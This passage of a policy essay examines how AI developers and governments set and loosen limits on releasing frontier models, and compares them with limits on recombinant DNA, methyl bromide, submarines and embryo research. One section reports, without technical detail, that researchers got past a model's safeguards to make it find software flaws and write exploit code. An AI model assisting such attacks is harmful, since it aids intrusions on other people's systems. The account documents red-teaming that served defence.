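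That reply is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI's choice of date. The company restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced the Critical rating. It also never published the controls as its standard for Critical models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are the safeguards the framework called for or just the ones that were ready at the end of August.

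Stopping everything might not have been safer, because researchers needed to run Astra to test its safeguards. The 2023 framework had explicitly allowed safety work to continue, but OpenAI left that permission out in 2025, so a literal halt would have blocked that work too. OpenAI could have restored the permission with a one-sentence amendment on 7 August, which would have made clear to everyone which rule now applied.

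OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it did not. On 18 August it wrote that it "will evolve" the document, which the press described as a rewrite. On 28 September, with Astra already on sale, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it released a second model rated Critical, again under the 2025 text. The expectation was weaker than a promise, but it was important because the update would have set the standard for Critical safeguards before OpenAI had a Critical model to sell. Instead, OpenAI chose the safeguards and judged whether they were sufficient in the same few weeks.

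It is also unclear who approved the release. *Path to Astra* says only what "we believe" about the safeguards, and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the chief executive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. He was writing about a later case in which OpenAI refused a release, and he gave it credit for that, but his objection applies more strongly when the company approves one.

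The framework did give OpenAI a reason to announce the danger early, and it led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. But in those weeks OpenAI learned that Astra was more dangerous than earlier models, so only the quality of the new safeguards could justify looser treatment. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how good those safeguards are.

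### How biologists loosened the rules on recombinant DNA

People may also loosen a limit because they learn that the danger is smaller than they feared. The usual example is recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from viruses or other microbes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. They also expected the rules to change as researchers learned more.

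The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. They prohibited six kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, the strictest requiring a sealed laboratory. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

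These rules set back some research. In 1977, the journalist Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, had used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material.

At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that scientists were very unlikely to accidentally turn *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, into one that could cause an epidemic. The strain had lived in laboratories for decades and was poor at colonising the human gut.

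The NIH also tested one of the feared scenarios directly. Under the strictest containment, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 bacteria. They then fed the live bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. In the first results, published in 1979, the mice did not become infected. Some related preparations did infect mice, but far less efficiently than the virus itself.

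The NIH loosened the guidelines in steps. In December 1978, it exempted some experiments and lowered the containment level for many others. In January 1980, it moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level. Before the 1978 revision, the NIH published its proposal for comment and its parent department held a public hearing. The department also enlarged the NIH's advisory committee and appointed more members who were not scientists in the field.

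The historian Susan Wright questions this account in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that the changes owed much to competition with foreign laboratories and new biotechnology companies, and to scientists' wish to avoid outside regulation. In her view, the reassuring summary of the Falmouth meeting concentrated on epidemics at the expense of other hazards, such as harm to individual laboratory workers. The NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it funded the research it regulated.

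Wright's criticism weakens the claim that evidence alone drove the change, but there was still evidence for it. Scientists could check the findings about K-12, and decades of safe use since then have largely supported the decision. The pressure to relax the rules arrived together with the evidence for doing so, as will probably happen in AI. A sound process has to produce a good decision even when the people running it want a particular outcome.

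### The same test for each change

| Change | What people had learned | Who reviewed it | Whether the old rule had applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Nothing published that made insiders seem less dangerous | The company's own board and trust | No, but it would have eight days later |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Tests were ambiguous, governments slow and rivals still racing | The company's own board and trust | It had not publicly stopped any model |
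| OpenAI's bar on release, April 2025 | The scoring method was flawed | OpenAI's advisory group and leadership | Probably not |
| OpenAI's halt at Critical, August 2026 | Astra was very dangerous, but its safeguards had improved | Not disclosed | Yes, and OpenAI reinterpreted it while it applied |
| NIH guidelines, 1978 to 1980 | The standard bacteria were safer than feared | An advisory committee, after public comment and a hearing | Yes, for two and a half years |

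The NIH is the only rule-maker here that loosened a limit mainly because the forbidden action looked safer. It did so after the limit had applied for years, which gave researchers time to run the polyoma experiment in a sealed laboratory and wait for the result. Anthropic dropped its promise before it had ever held back a model under it, so it had no such period to find out whether the danger was smaller than it had feared.

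AI developers will find it harder to collect this kind of evidence. K-12 changed little, so a finding from 1977 still held in 1980. A new model can have abilities that the last one lacked, so the tests the old model passed may provide little evidence about the new one. Evidence about safeguards, such as how long expert attackers need to defeat a filter, carries over more easily, but developers still have to repeat the safeguard tests when the model changes.

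A delay before looser rules take effect would have helped in some of these cases. If Anthropic could have applied looser rules only to models it had not yet begun training, Opus 4 would have had to meet the original security standard, and the promise to pause would still have covered the first Mythos-class model. The same delay would have hindered biologists little in 1978, since they could have begun new experiments under the new guidelines. It would not have helped with Astra, because OpenAI changed how it acted under the text without changing the text itself. Preventing that would have required someone other than OpenAI to decide what "halt further development" meant.

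## Government permission before release

Unlike an authoriser inside a company, a government that approves releases earns nothing from the launch. It can fine a developer or force a model offline, and the developer cannot overrule it or quietly rewrite its rules. But the government needs staff who can judge the evidence and a law that gives it this power. The public also needs protection against officials who would use the power for other ends. In the summer of 2026, the US government held back models from two companies without a law written for the purpose.

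### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had declined to sign a similar order on 21 May because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the time given to the government to examine a model fell from 90 days in the earlier draft to 30 in the final order.

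*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days come before release to those partners, although press reports often described them as a review before public release.

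The order does not require a developer to wait for the government's findings, and it gives nobody the power to refuse a release. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That disclaimer covers only one section of the order. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department has long had the power to control exports. Ten days later, the department used that power against Anthropic, which contradicted the spirit of the order but probably not its wording.

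The order's trigger is also narrow because it depends only on cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only mediocre hacking abilities would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### How Fable 5 went offline

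Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Mondaq (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

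Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The letter therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

The government gave little explanation for its directive. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

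The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code. The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders know only Anthropic's technical case in detail.

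Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product. A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) cites section 744.22(b) of the export rules as the legal basis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision resulted from the government's own evaluation of the risks.

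Skipping that review let the department act within days of the release, which would be valuable if a model were about to cause serious harm. It also meant no other department had to agree before hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product.

### What ended the ban

On 26 June, the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a second letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls lasted 18 days and the public went without Fable for 19, so some sources give the first figure and others the second.

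Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises.

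Lutnick said the department had evaluated the risks that the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By that account, the department lifted the controls because the safeguards had improved. But Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new filter does not fully explain the decision. The department may have had other evidence, or the promises may have mattered more to it than the filter.

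The government never stated how strong Fable's safeguards had to be. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry, because no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to them. This argument is persuasive if the Amazon report was all the government had. A regulator that permits releases has to accept some successful attacks and decide which are serious enough to take a model offline. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

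The ban also harmed people who had no part in the dispute. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian teams had lost access to Anthropic's models. Security teams in allied countries lost a tool they used for defence. Anthropic complied with the directive and did not challenge it in court.

### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at the end of June. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration considered the model about as capable as Mythos and asked the company to limit it to a small number of government-approved partners. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

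OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly when it launched the preview on 26 June, saying that it had started with a few trusted partners at the government's request and had shared their names with officials. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026).

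The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. For 12 days, then, OpenAI had a finished model it wanted to sell widely but sold it only to customers the government had accepted. Officials did not have to prove the model dangerous or go to court. In practice, this is the closest the United States has come to a standing default limit on a frontier model.

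The Fable case began under the opposite default, since Anthropic released the model first and the government then stopped it. After seeing that happen, OpenAI agreed to wait two weeks. Both arrangements differed greatly from the order Trump had signed earlier that month.

| Part of a limit | In the executive order | In practice in June |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classified test of cyber ability | For Fable, a reported jailbreak; for GPT-5.6, a judgement that it matched Mythos |
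| Forbidden action | None | For Fable and Mythos, use by foreign nationals without a licence; for GPT-5.6, wider release, by request |
| Authoriser | Nobody has the power to refuse | The commerce secretary for Anthropic, the White House for OpenAI |
| Standard of evidence | Not stated | Not published |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days | None announced |

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the framework in early August, about when the order required it, but the White House did not publish it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that nobody outside could tell which models it covered.

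Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to get a particular score, and detailed results could show attackers what to try. But De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have combined secret methods with public thresholds for decades. For example, the government published the length of encryption key that required a licence while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly announce which abilities bring an AI model under review without releasing the test questions.

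Unless the government publishes its rules, developers cannot plan for a review and the public cannot evaluate it. De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension, and what happens when they run out. By August, about 100 organisations had early access under the government's process, but the government had published no criteria for selecting them. A small security company left off the list could not know whether it had failed a test or had no contacts in Washington. The administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

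De Mooy wants models to be released automatically when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop them. This would protect developers from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the government had too few staff to finish testing it. A standing default limit would instead put pressure on the government to hire more reviewers.

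### Whether developers needed permission

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was now deciding which companies got early access to models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, the official also said that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models.

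The denial accurately describes the executive order. It is also legally convenient, since Just Security argues that courts would quickly strike down a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. But three weeks earlier the Commerce Department had listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5 without a licence, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. The denial also conflicts with Altman's memo, although he may have described an informal conversation as an approval.

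A better test is what would happen to a developer that released a powerful model without asking. Kessler gave a partial answer at his hearing in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. His reply, which developers had to take seriously after Fable, was that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

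*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the order a de facto and involuntary licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, later described it in nearly the same words.

They are right about GPT-5.6, but the June arrangements lacked some features of a standing limit. No public rule required the next developer to wait, and officials could drop the practice without announcing it. A developer that expected officials to be busy or friendly could decide not to ask for permission. The system probably delayed some releases that a written rule would have allowed, and it might not have caught a dangerous model from a company willing to take the risk.

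Unwritten rules also make it easier for officials to punish an opponent or favour a friend. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models when it imposed the export controls. The Center for American Progress imagines a government giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, and the Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But if officials don't have to publish their reasons, outsiders may be unable to tell an honest decision from a corrupt one.

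In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic thought the directive met none of these conditions.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the administration moved away from this kind of control when Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

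Each company agreed to four layers of checks, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It would monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to hack systems. An internal team would verify that the monitoring worked, and outside auditors would check it independently. An independent committee of the board would read the audit reports and make the company fix any problems.

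None of these summaries mentions a duty to hold a model until someone approves it. The auditors examine the company's controls, so a company with excellent controls could still release a model whose risk the public would consider unacceptable. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". It still goes further than the executive order in one respect, because auditors and a board committee would keep checking the model after release.

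iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on 4 December, after another meeting in Washington, that the companies had now committed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. The independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they have complied. These dates will make it easier to see whether the companies keep these commitments, if someone publishes the result.

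Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that Clayton told CNBC the group's first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the group's reported charter raises the question of whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. The group has 120 days to report to Trump, so its deadline would be in early February if the period began when he announced the group.

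The Accord did not repeal the executive order or limit the Commerce Department's powers. A developer in December 2026 therefore operates under a public promise of self-policing and an unpublished review framework, and could still receive another letter from the commerce secretary.

### China's filing before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, set a general rule. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China if it offers the service to the public and the service is capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people, a description that nearly any chatbot meets.

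Formally, this is a filing rather than a licence, and the older algorithm rules that the Measures refer to let a company file up to ten working days after launch. In practice, the regulator examines and tests a generative AI service first, and the company waits until the filing is accepted before opening the service to the public. Baidu, for example, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it fully only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance. As with GPT-5.6, the practice is stricter than the text, but China applies it routinely and publishes the names of the services that pass.

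The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. So a government can require permission for hundreds of AI services without stopping the industry, although these figures don't show how many companies gave up or changed their products to pass.

China's limit mainly addresses different risks. Those listed in a technical document from February 2024 range from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy. The document required companies to test their models with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank and to get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. That pass rate makes some sense for a chatbot that should usually avoid offensive or politically forbidden answers. It would not protect against biological weapons,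 since the 100 permitted failures could include complete instructions for making one.

The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore use a dangerous model internally, or sell it only abroad, without filing under this rule. China's system is evidence that a state can enforce a default limit on public launches, at least when it already has extensive power over companies and the internet. It provides much less evidence about whether reviewers can find dangerous abilities in a frontier model.

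### India's permission rule lasted two weeks

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry advised online platforms that they needed the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The platforms also had to label the models' output as possibly wrong. The ministry acted shortly after Google's Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered the government.

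The advisory specified what was forbidden and who could authorise it, but little else. It did not define "unreliable", a word that could describe every language model then on sale. It also set no test to pass, did not specify what evidence to submit, and gave the ministry no deadline to answer.

Founders and investors protested that the rule would cripple small companies. Within days, the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labels but dropped the permission requirement.

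This was erosion, because no evidence had emerged in those two weeks that untested models were safer than previously thought. But the rule was too vague to be worth keeping. If the ministry had begun with a narrow class of models and a published test, it would have had a specific rule to defend when companies objected.

### The EU leaves the decision to the developer

By default, the EU's AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval. A developer whose model passes the threshold for systemic risk must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information and test the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. From August 2026, the Act allows fines for these developers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is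 higher.

The voluntary Code of Practice reverses the default for companies that sign it. A signatory must define in advance the level of systemic risk it would accept, with a safety margin for the limits of its tests. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take further measures, such as adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market, and assess the risks again.

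The signatory decides this itself. It sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release, but does not have to wait for a reply. The Code resembles Google DeepMind's framework, except that an official with legal powers receives the reasoning and can question it. A developer that sets its acceptable level of risk very high, or finds every risk acceptable, would have to explain this to the office that can recommend action against it.

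Signing is optional. Meta refused, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule about acceptable risk. A company that does not sign still has to comply with the Act, but it can argue that it meets the Act's broad duties in some other way.

### California can enforce a developer's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also leaves the release decision to the developer. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. If a developer does not follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1m for each violation.

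Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will attack a model's cyber safeguards for four weeks before release. A rival launches a similar model, and the developer releases its own after only two weeks of testing. The attorney general only has to show that the developer skipped the other two weeks. Showing that the model is dangerous isn't required, and might be impossible on the available evidence.

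The developer can largely avoid this by making vaguer promises, such as to reduce risk "sufficiently". It can also change four weeks to two before the launch, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. And the law reaches the framework that a company publishes to comply with it, which for OpenAI is a separate document from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can therefore decide, to some extent, which of its promises the state may enforce. (SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company cannot safely claim to follow a voluntary policy that it has abandoned.)

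The penalty is also small. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic earns $1m in about eight minutes. The publicity of a lawsuit and the documents prosecutors might obtain probably deter a company of that size more than the fine does.

Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit. Before acting, California's attorney general has to learn that a company cut its testing short, and the company's own report may not reveal it. An auditor with access to internal records could compare the test dates with the release date. The audit would make a developer's promises easier to enforce, but it would not require those promises to meet a minimum level of safety or let the auditor block a launch.

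### New York's lost prohibition

New York came closer to a real limit. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage.

Even that version did not require developers to get anyone's permission. The developer would have judged the risk, and the attorney general could have sued if the judgement was unreasonable. But it set a standard that developers could not write for themselves. If a developer had published an alarming assessment and released the model anyway, the assessment would have been evidence against the developer in court.

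Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amendments, which became law in March 2026, removed the prohibition and kept duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York weakened its limit before the limit had applied to any model. A common standard saves companies from complying with conflicting state laws, and a term as broad as "unreasonable risk" would have led to years of litigation, but neither reason for the change concerns whether such deployments had become safer.

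## Limits in other technologies that lasted

The oldest of the AI limits dates from 2023, so it is too early to tell whether any of them will last. Three default prohibitions in other fields have held for 20 to 60 years, although people kept asking for exceptions. They cover a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, submarines in the US Navy, and human embryos in British laboratories.

### Critical uses of methyl bromide

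Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, fungi and weeds. Farmers injected it into soil before planting crops such as strawberries, and other businesses used it on buildings and stored goods. It also destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing it by 1 January 2005, and developing countries by 2015.

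The treaty's members can exempt a use if it is "critical". *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, lists the criteria. The government that applies must determine that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market, and that growers have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Growers must have done everything feasible to reduce their use and emissions, and existing stocks must be too small to meet the need. Industrialised countries must also have a research programme to develop replacements, so that they cannot keep claiming that no alternative exists without looking for one.

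Governments normally have to reapply every year for exemptions from the Montreal Protocol's ban on methyl bromide. American growers send their requests to the US government by 15 September, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, and the government passes on those that qualify. A technical committee, which had 18 members from around the world in 2024, then recommends the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing. Its members declare their interests on the Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC members* page. All the treaty's members make the final decision together. For 2007, the European Community asked for 1,240 tonnes and got 689.

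| Year | Exempted for industrialised countries (tonnes) | Exempted for developing countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2008 | 6,990 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2011 | 2,343 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2014 | 484 | Ban not yet in force |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

The system started badly. Congress had already moved the US end date from 2001 to 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2004). American agribusiness then sought exemptions, which some other treaty members resisted, according to Morrissey (2006). The United States received an exemption for 9,553 tonnes for 2005, 60% of the total. Pesticide Action Network complained in *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) that the exemption amounted to 37% of the country's 1991 baseline and would raise its consumption in the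 year the ban began. American companies reported holding 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the US exemption, so the members probably did not apply the test on stocks strictly.

Yet the exempted amount fell by about a third every year until 2014. The last user was a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada, which received the same 5.261 tonnes each year for six years. The island's government allowed a mixture of methyl bromide and chloropicrin, another fumigant, but not chloropicrin alone, because it feared contaminating the groundwater. The committee pointed out that a survey had found no chloropicrin in the water, even though the nursery was already using it in the mixture. The exemption had become routine, but by then it was tiny and Canada still had to justify it every year. The Montreal Protocol's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed 2.85 tonnes for 2025 and recorded Canada's promise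 not to apply for 2026.

### The uses that escaped the ban

The treaty never capped the use of methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which stops pests from crossing borders with traded goods. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) puts this use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, some 2,000 times the critical-use exemption for that year. TEAP's *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025) gave a figure of about 10,000 tonnes, so the panel's estimates vary.

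The exemption also gives countries a reason to classify other uses as quarantine. The United States is the only country that classifies nursery soil fumigation this way. It reported up to 1,476 tonnes for this purpose in 2009, while other countries had to phase out the same use or defend it as critical. Some users don't report at all, and researchers have detected unexplained emissions from China of roughly 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. The atmospheric concentration of methyl bromide has hardly fallen since 2019.

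The uncapped uses of methyl bromide suggest that better substitutes alone do not explain the treaty's apparent success. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026) finds that virtually all pre-shipment uses, about 3,000 tonnes, have effective alternatives, yet exporters still use methyl bromide. Substitutes replaced it much faster where users needed permission every year. The comparison is imperfect, because importing countries often insist on the treatment, and New Zealand and China have sharply reduced their quarantine use without a cap.

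Money and trade rules also helped. Developing countries had replaced 91.5% of their controlled uses by their 2015 deadline, largely through projects financed by the treaty's fund and other donors. In 1997 the members banned trade in methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted the treaty's controls on it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). A country therefore could not avoid the limit by staying outside the controls and selling to the members.

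### How the US Navy certifies a submarine

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst and let in seawater. The reactor shut down, and the crew could not force enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, studied the Navy's response. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes a warning from Thresher's last stay in a shipyard. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. The yard used a new ultrasonic test on as many as it could without delaying the vessel. Of the 145 joints it tested, 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints would have been substandard.

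Within two months the Navy had set up a programme called SUBSAFE. Under its rules, a submarine may not dive to its full depth until the Navy has certified every part that keeps the sea out or lets the crew recover from flooding. For each part, the builder must supply "objective quality evidence", a record of a measurement or test that someone else can verify. Without that record, the Navy cannot certify the part, even if the work was done well. Crews and shipyards must also document any later work on these parts and repeat certain inspections on schedule, or the submarine loses its clearance for full depth.

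Leveson attributes much of the programme's success to its separation of powers. A programme manager is responsible for the submarine's cost and schedule. A separate technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager can choose only among those. A safety and quality office, independent of both, checks that everyone has followed the rules.

Suppose a valve is slightly thinner than the specification allows, and a replacement would take four months. The manager cannot waive the requirement and has to ask the technical authority, whose engineers might accept the valve after further tests, restrict the submarine's depth until the new one arrives, or refuse. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia compared this system with NASA's and found that the Navy set achievable requirements and granted few waivers.

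The Navy also kept the programme narrow. SUBSAFE staff can concentrate on flooding because separate rules cover fires, weapons and the nuclear reactor. Auditors check headquarters as well as shipyards and individual submarines.

### SUBSAFE's record

Before 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every two to three years on average, according to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. It has never lost one certified under SUBSAFE. USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board, was not certified. The Navy had postponed some of the submarine's safety work and was operating it under a depth restriction. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, and the Navy believes that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it. The loss therefore doesn't count against certification, but it shows that the Navy at first let operational needs delay the programme.

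This record is much stronger evidence than the shuttle's 24 safe flights. At the earlier rate of one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years since 1963. It has lost no certified submarine, which rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one every 21 years. But the calculation cannot separate the effect of SUBSAFE from that of better submarines and training. Britain's navy, under its own rules, has not lost a submarine at sea since 1951.

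SUBSAFE also weakened for a while. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had ordered a review of the whole programme in 1984 to check whether people were still following it strictly. Audits then found discrepancies, and failures of certified parts raised doubts about the quality of the work. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality office in 1985, more than 20 years after Thresher. SUBSAFE lasted partly because the Navy looked for signs of weakening before it lost another submarine.

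Objective evidence can also be forged. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. She pleaded guilty in 2021. No submarine is known to have been lost as a result, but the Navy had to pay to check and monitor the affected vessels. A rule that relies on records needs some independent tests of the parts.

### Embryo research under licence

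Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. A statutory regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), can license fertility treatment and research, but it cannot license anyone to keep an embryo beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes earlier. Breaching this limit is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

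A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the 14-day limit on human embryo research in 1984. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the process in which the embryo's main layers form, appears around that day. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* explains that an embryo can no longer split into twins after this point. Warnock defended a fixed number on practical grounds, saying that "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). An inspector can check compliance by comparing two dates in a laboratory's records, without judging whether the research is valuable.

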